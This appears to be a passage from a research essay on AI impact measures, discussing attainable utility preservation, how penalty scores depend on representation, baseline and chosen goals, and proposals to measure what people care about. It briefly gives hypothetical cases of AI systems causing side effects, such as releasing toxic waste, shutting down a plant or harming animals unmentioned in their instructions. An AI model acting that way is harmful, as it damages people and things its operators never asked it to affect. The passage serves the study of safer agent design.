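Attainable utility replaces the list of tests with a list of goals. It treats an act's impact as the change in how well an agent could achieve those goals. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, write the agent's reward for taking action a in state s as

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where R is the reward for the task, ∅ is doing nothing, n is the number of extra goals and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Because of the absolute value, the agent pays for gaining abilities as well as for losing them.

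To calculate Qᵢ, we need the probability of each outcome under each sequence of later actions, and the reward that goal i assigns to each outcome. The model's equations affect Qᵢ only by determining those probabilities. So two models with the same actions, outcomes, goals and predictions give the same penalty, even if one treats as a value what the other treats as part of a mechanism.

For example, suppose one goal is to make tomorrow evening as warm as possible and the other is to make it as cool as possible, each with a reward of one point per degree. Tomorrow morning is 18 degrees and the window is shut again. If the agent can only leave the heater alone tomorrow, turning the dial today lowers the evening temperature from 23 degrees to 18. The first goal loses 5 points and the second gains 5, so the average size of the change is 5. If the agent can also switch the heater on or off by hand,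 it can still reach either 23 or 18 degrees, and turning the dial scores 0.

| What the agent can do tomorrow | Open the window | Turn the dial | Reverse the heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the heater alone | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Switch it on or off by hand | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Switch it by hand and change the wiring | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are the same in the three-variable and five-variable models, but they depend on what the agent can do afterwards. An agent that can rewire heaters as easily as it flips switches gets no penalty for reversing a heater, because it could always undo the change. The residents may not be able to undo it, yet the formula uses the agent's abilities in place of theirs. The designer could calculate the residents' abilities instead, but would then need to know what they can do and what they might want.

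The scores also depend on whose goals are on the list. Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters a lot to commuters who are running late and hardly at all to anyone else. The scores depend on the baseline too, which in this formula is doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing would probably cause a crash if the agent were driving a car on a motorway. Turner and colleagues themselves describe the choice of baseline as "more of an art than a science".

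### Random goals and the number of states

Designers who don't want to choose goals can draw them at random. For each goal, Turner and colleagues give every state a random reward between 0 and 1. But the goals then depend on how the modeller divides the world into states.

Suppose an agent can later choose among three end states if it does nothing, while a certain act commits it to one of them. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4 and a single one averages 1/2, so the act lowers the agent's reward by 1/4 on average. Now suppose the modeller describes that one end state as a million distinct states that look alike. If the agent can choose among them, the best of their rewards is almost 1, so committing to this group lowers the agent's reward by practically nothing.

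Turner answers this objection in *MDPs are not subjective*, which concerns a related measure of an agent's power. He argues that the agent's encoding of its observations and actions, together with the dynamics of its task, determines the states, so the modeller doesn't get to choose them. For example, someone could claim that being caught by a ghost in the video game Pac-Man leads to an enormous number of different states, but inspecting the agent's encoding would show that this is false.

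This reply seems right for a given agent, but the designer still chooses the encoding. Turner's argument also requires that what the agent sees next depend only on what it sees now and what it does. An agent that observes only the room's temperature doesn't meet this condition if somebody might turn the dial, because 18 degrees can be followed by different temperatures depending on the dial's setting. Its observations would have to include the dial. If two agents encode the room differently, random goals over their states can give the same act different penalties. The invariance shown above holds only when the goals refer to the same outcomes in both models.

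Turner and colleagues tested the measure in two small grid worlds, one where the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner and another where it could bump into a person. They trained one agent with the penalty and one without, then graded both on 1,000 new random goals, as though each agent had learned its true goal after ten steps. The agent with the penalty did better on 780 of the goals in the crate world but only 493 in the other, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

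The experiments also scored the agents on a goal that punished the side effect. The agent with the penalty scored 472 points more than the other agent in the crate world and 495 more in the other world. On the opposite goal, it scored only 2 points less in the crate world and 20 less in the other. So it preserved its ability to pursue two opposite goals, which is the purpose of the measure. But the experiments didn't vary how the agents encoded their surroundings, so they provide no evidence about how much the encoding matters.

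### Is world state the wrong abstraction?

Turner has also argued that impact is not mainly about the state of the world. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he considers the idea that impact is a change in the identities of objects. Losing your keys, failing a critical exam or being locked in a room would have almost no impact by that definition, although each can be a disaster for the person involved. Jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would be an enormous physical change, but it would affect no one's plans. He concludes that an event can matter only if something physical differs, but that many physical differences don't matter.

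He also uses changes of world model as evidence. A person who learns that steam is made of molecules doesn't feel differently about a large bonus, because the money still buys the same things. On his account, an ontology only has to be good enough to represent what the person cares about.

His argument applies to mechanisms as well as to states. If an agent reverses a heater in a building that nobody will ever enter again, a structural count gives the same score as it would in an occupied house. A measure based on people's attainable utility gives 0, which seems closer to what most people mean by a big deal.

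The commenter riceissa objected that an agent would need to understand human values and concepts in detail to know whether an act had a high impact in this sense. Comparing states looks easier. Matthew Barnett replied that the goals in an impact measure may not have to be very accurate. Maximising a slightly wrong goal might cause a catastrophe, but a penalty based on slightly wrong goals could still discourage one. Turner wrote that his theory describes why people find things impactful, and that what to build is a separate question. He expected that the most promising designs would not need value learning.

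If structural impact is measured in the agent's own representation, the score still depends on that representation. Ricardo Meneghin defended measures based on states by arguing that a useful agent already represents what matters. It ignores the air molecules it pushes aside as it moves, but it has to represent people in detail if they are important enough to affect its plans. The designer could therefore measure impact in the agent's representation without extra work. But that representation reflects what matters for the agent's own task. Two equally useful agents can still represent the same dial differently, one as a constant and the other as a variable, and so give different structural scores for turning it.

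The measure also has trouble with mistaken beliefs, as in John Wentworth's example of people who want to make ghosts happy. Turner added a case where a person is unknowingly about to drive off a cliff. If they keep thinking, they will notice the danger and lower their estimate of what they can achieve. An agent that tried to preserve that estimate would distract them. Turner agreed that the formal definitions were not yet good enough to serve as an agent's explicit objective.

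### Scores over many representations

A designer could score an act in many representations instead of choosing one, then use the highest or lowest score. Using the highest would be the cautious choice, since it would penalize any act that changes a mechanism in at least one representation. Using the lowest would penalize only acts that change a mechanism in all of them.

Without limits on the class of models, neither the lowest nor the highest score is useful. For the equation count, the lowest score of every act is 0, because a modeller can always add a variable that selects which equation applies. The highest score has no upper limit. For example, a model could include the heater's state H and n thermometers that all show the evening temperature, with n as large as the modeller likes, but omit the morning temperature M. Opening the window would then change every thermometer's equation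 from 18 + 5H to 15 + 5H, which makes n mechanism changes. If the model included M instead of H, turning the dial and reversing the heater would also change n equations each.

Dividing the count by the number of variables would not help. Each of these models has n + 1 variables, so all three acts would score n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as the modeller adds thermometers.

Averaging the scores across models initially seems more promising. Suppose the designer accepts only the three larger models of the heated room, all of which predict combinations of the acts correctly. Opening the window scores 0 in all three, turning the dial scores 1 in one, and reversing the heater scores 1 in two. The averages are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which rank the acts as most people would probably expect.

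But this order comes from the choice of models. The class includes a model with the dial but not the wiring, and leaves out an equally accurate model with the wiring but not the dial. In the missing model, turning the dial scores 1 and reversing the heater scores 0. If we add it to the class, both acts average 1/2.

A designer could give simpler models more weight, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe the models. In the urn example, a language with a short word for the total number of balls favours a different pair of variables from a language with short words only for the number of each colour. The designer would therefore still be choosing between variables when choosing a language.

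Taking the highest score over every possible test has a similar problem. If tests may set only the morning temperature, the largest change in the evening temperature is 0 for opening the window, 5 for turning the dial and 10 for reversing the heater, which is a sensible result. But if tests may do anything, one could install a furnace that starts whenever someone has opened the window. Opening the window would then score higher than reversing the heater if the furnace were hot enough. The designer has to exclude such tests as irrelevant, which requires judging which situations matter to people.

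### Variables that people care about

The designer could make that judgement openly and define the measure with variables that people care about. In the heated room, the residents could say that they want to know how warm the evenings are and that they expect to open windows and turn the dial. This gives the tests in the second row of the first table, where only reversing the heater has a positive score. The residents only have to name what they want to rely on, without saying whether warmer evenings are better.

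Lindner and colleagues show why the choice of variable matters with the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction releases two tonnes of mostly toxic waste and another releases five tonnes of oxygen. If both produce the desired chemical equally fast, the system will choose the toxic reaction. A larger penalty doesn't fix this, and a large enough one makes the system shut the plant down. If the penalty covers only toxic waste, the system chooses the reaction that releases oxygen.

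The word "toxic" brings values into the measure, though, and impact measures were appealing because designers would not have to specify values. A list of variables can also be incomplete. If nobody thinks to include the damp in the walls, an agent can make the house mouldy without penalty.

Researchers have tried to get the information from people without asking for a complete list. Lindner and colleagues describe methods in which the agent asks a person which features of the environment it may change. In other methods, the agent infers what people care about from how it finds their surroundings. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that somebody has been careful with it. But *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) notes that this inference assumes the correct reward is a weighted sum of features of the state. Someone has to supply those features before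 the agent can learn their weights.

Lindner and colleagues also suggest using a high impact score as a signal to ask the designer for feedback, instead of as a penalty. An imperfect choice of variables would then do less harm, because a false alarm would lead the agent to ask an unnecessary question instead of avoiding a useful action. Feedback would not help with effects the variables leave out, because the agent would have no reason to ask about them.

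In many evaluations of language-model agents, researchers already choose the relevant effects by hand. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied unrequested changes at evaluation time, for example by having another model imitate the agent's tools so that risky actions have no real consequences. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals when their instructions never mention the harm. Such a test can be precise about one effect because its designers decided that animals matter, but it gives no general measure of how much else an agent has changed.

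The variables people use also change with what they can do. In another comment on the post, Kaj Sotala argued that people form concepts as tools for getting what they value. A pile of money a few steps away is within reach whichever direction it is in. Money on the moon and money at a distant star are both out of reach, so moving money from the moon to the star has no impact on anyone who wants to spend it. Sotala gives the example of land ownership, which once extended upwards without limit because nobody had a reason to set one. People revised the concept when air travel became possible. A measure that used the old concept would have counted every flight over private land as trespassing.
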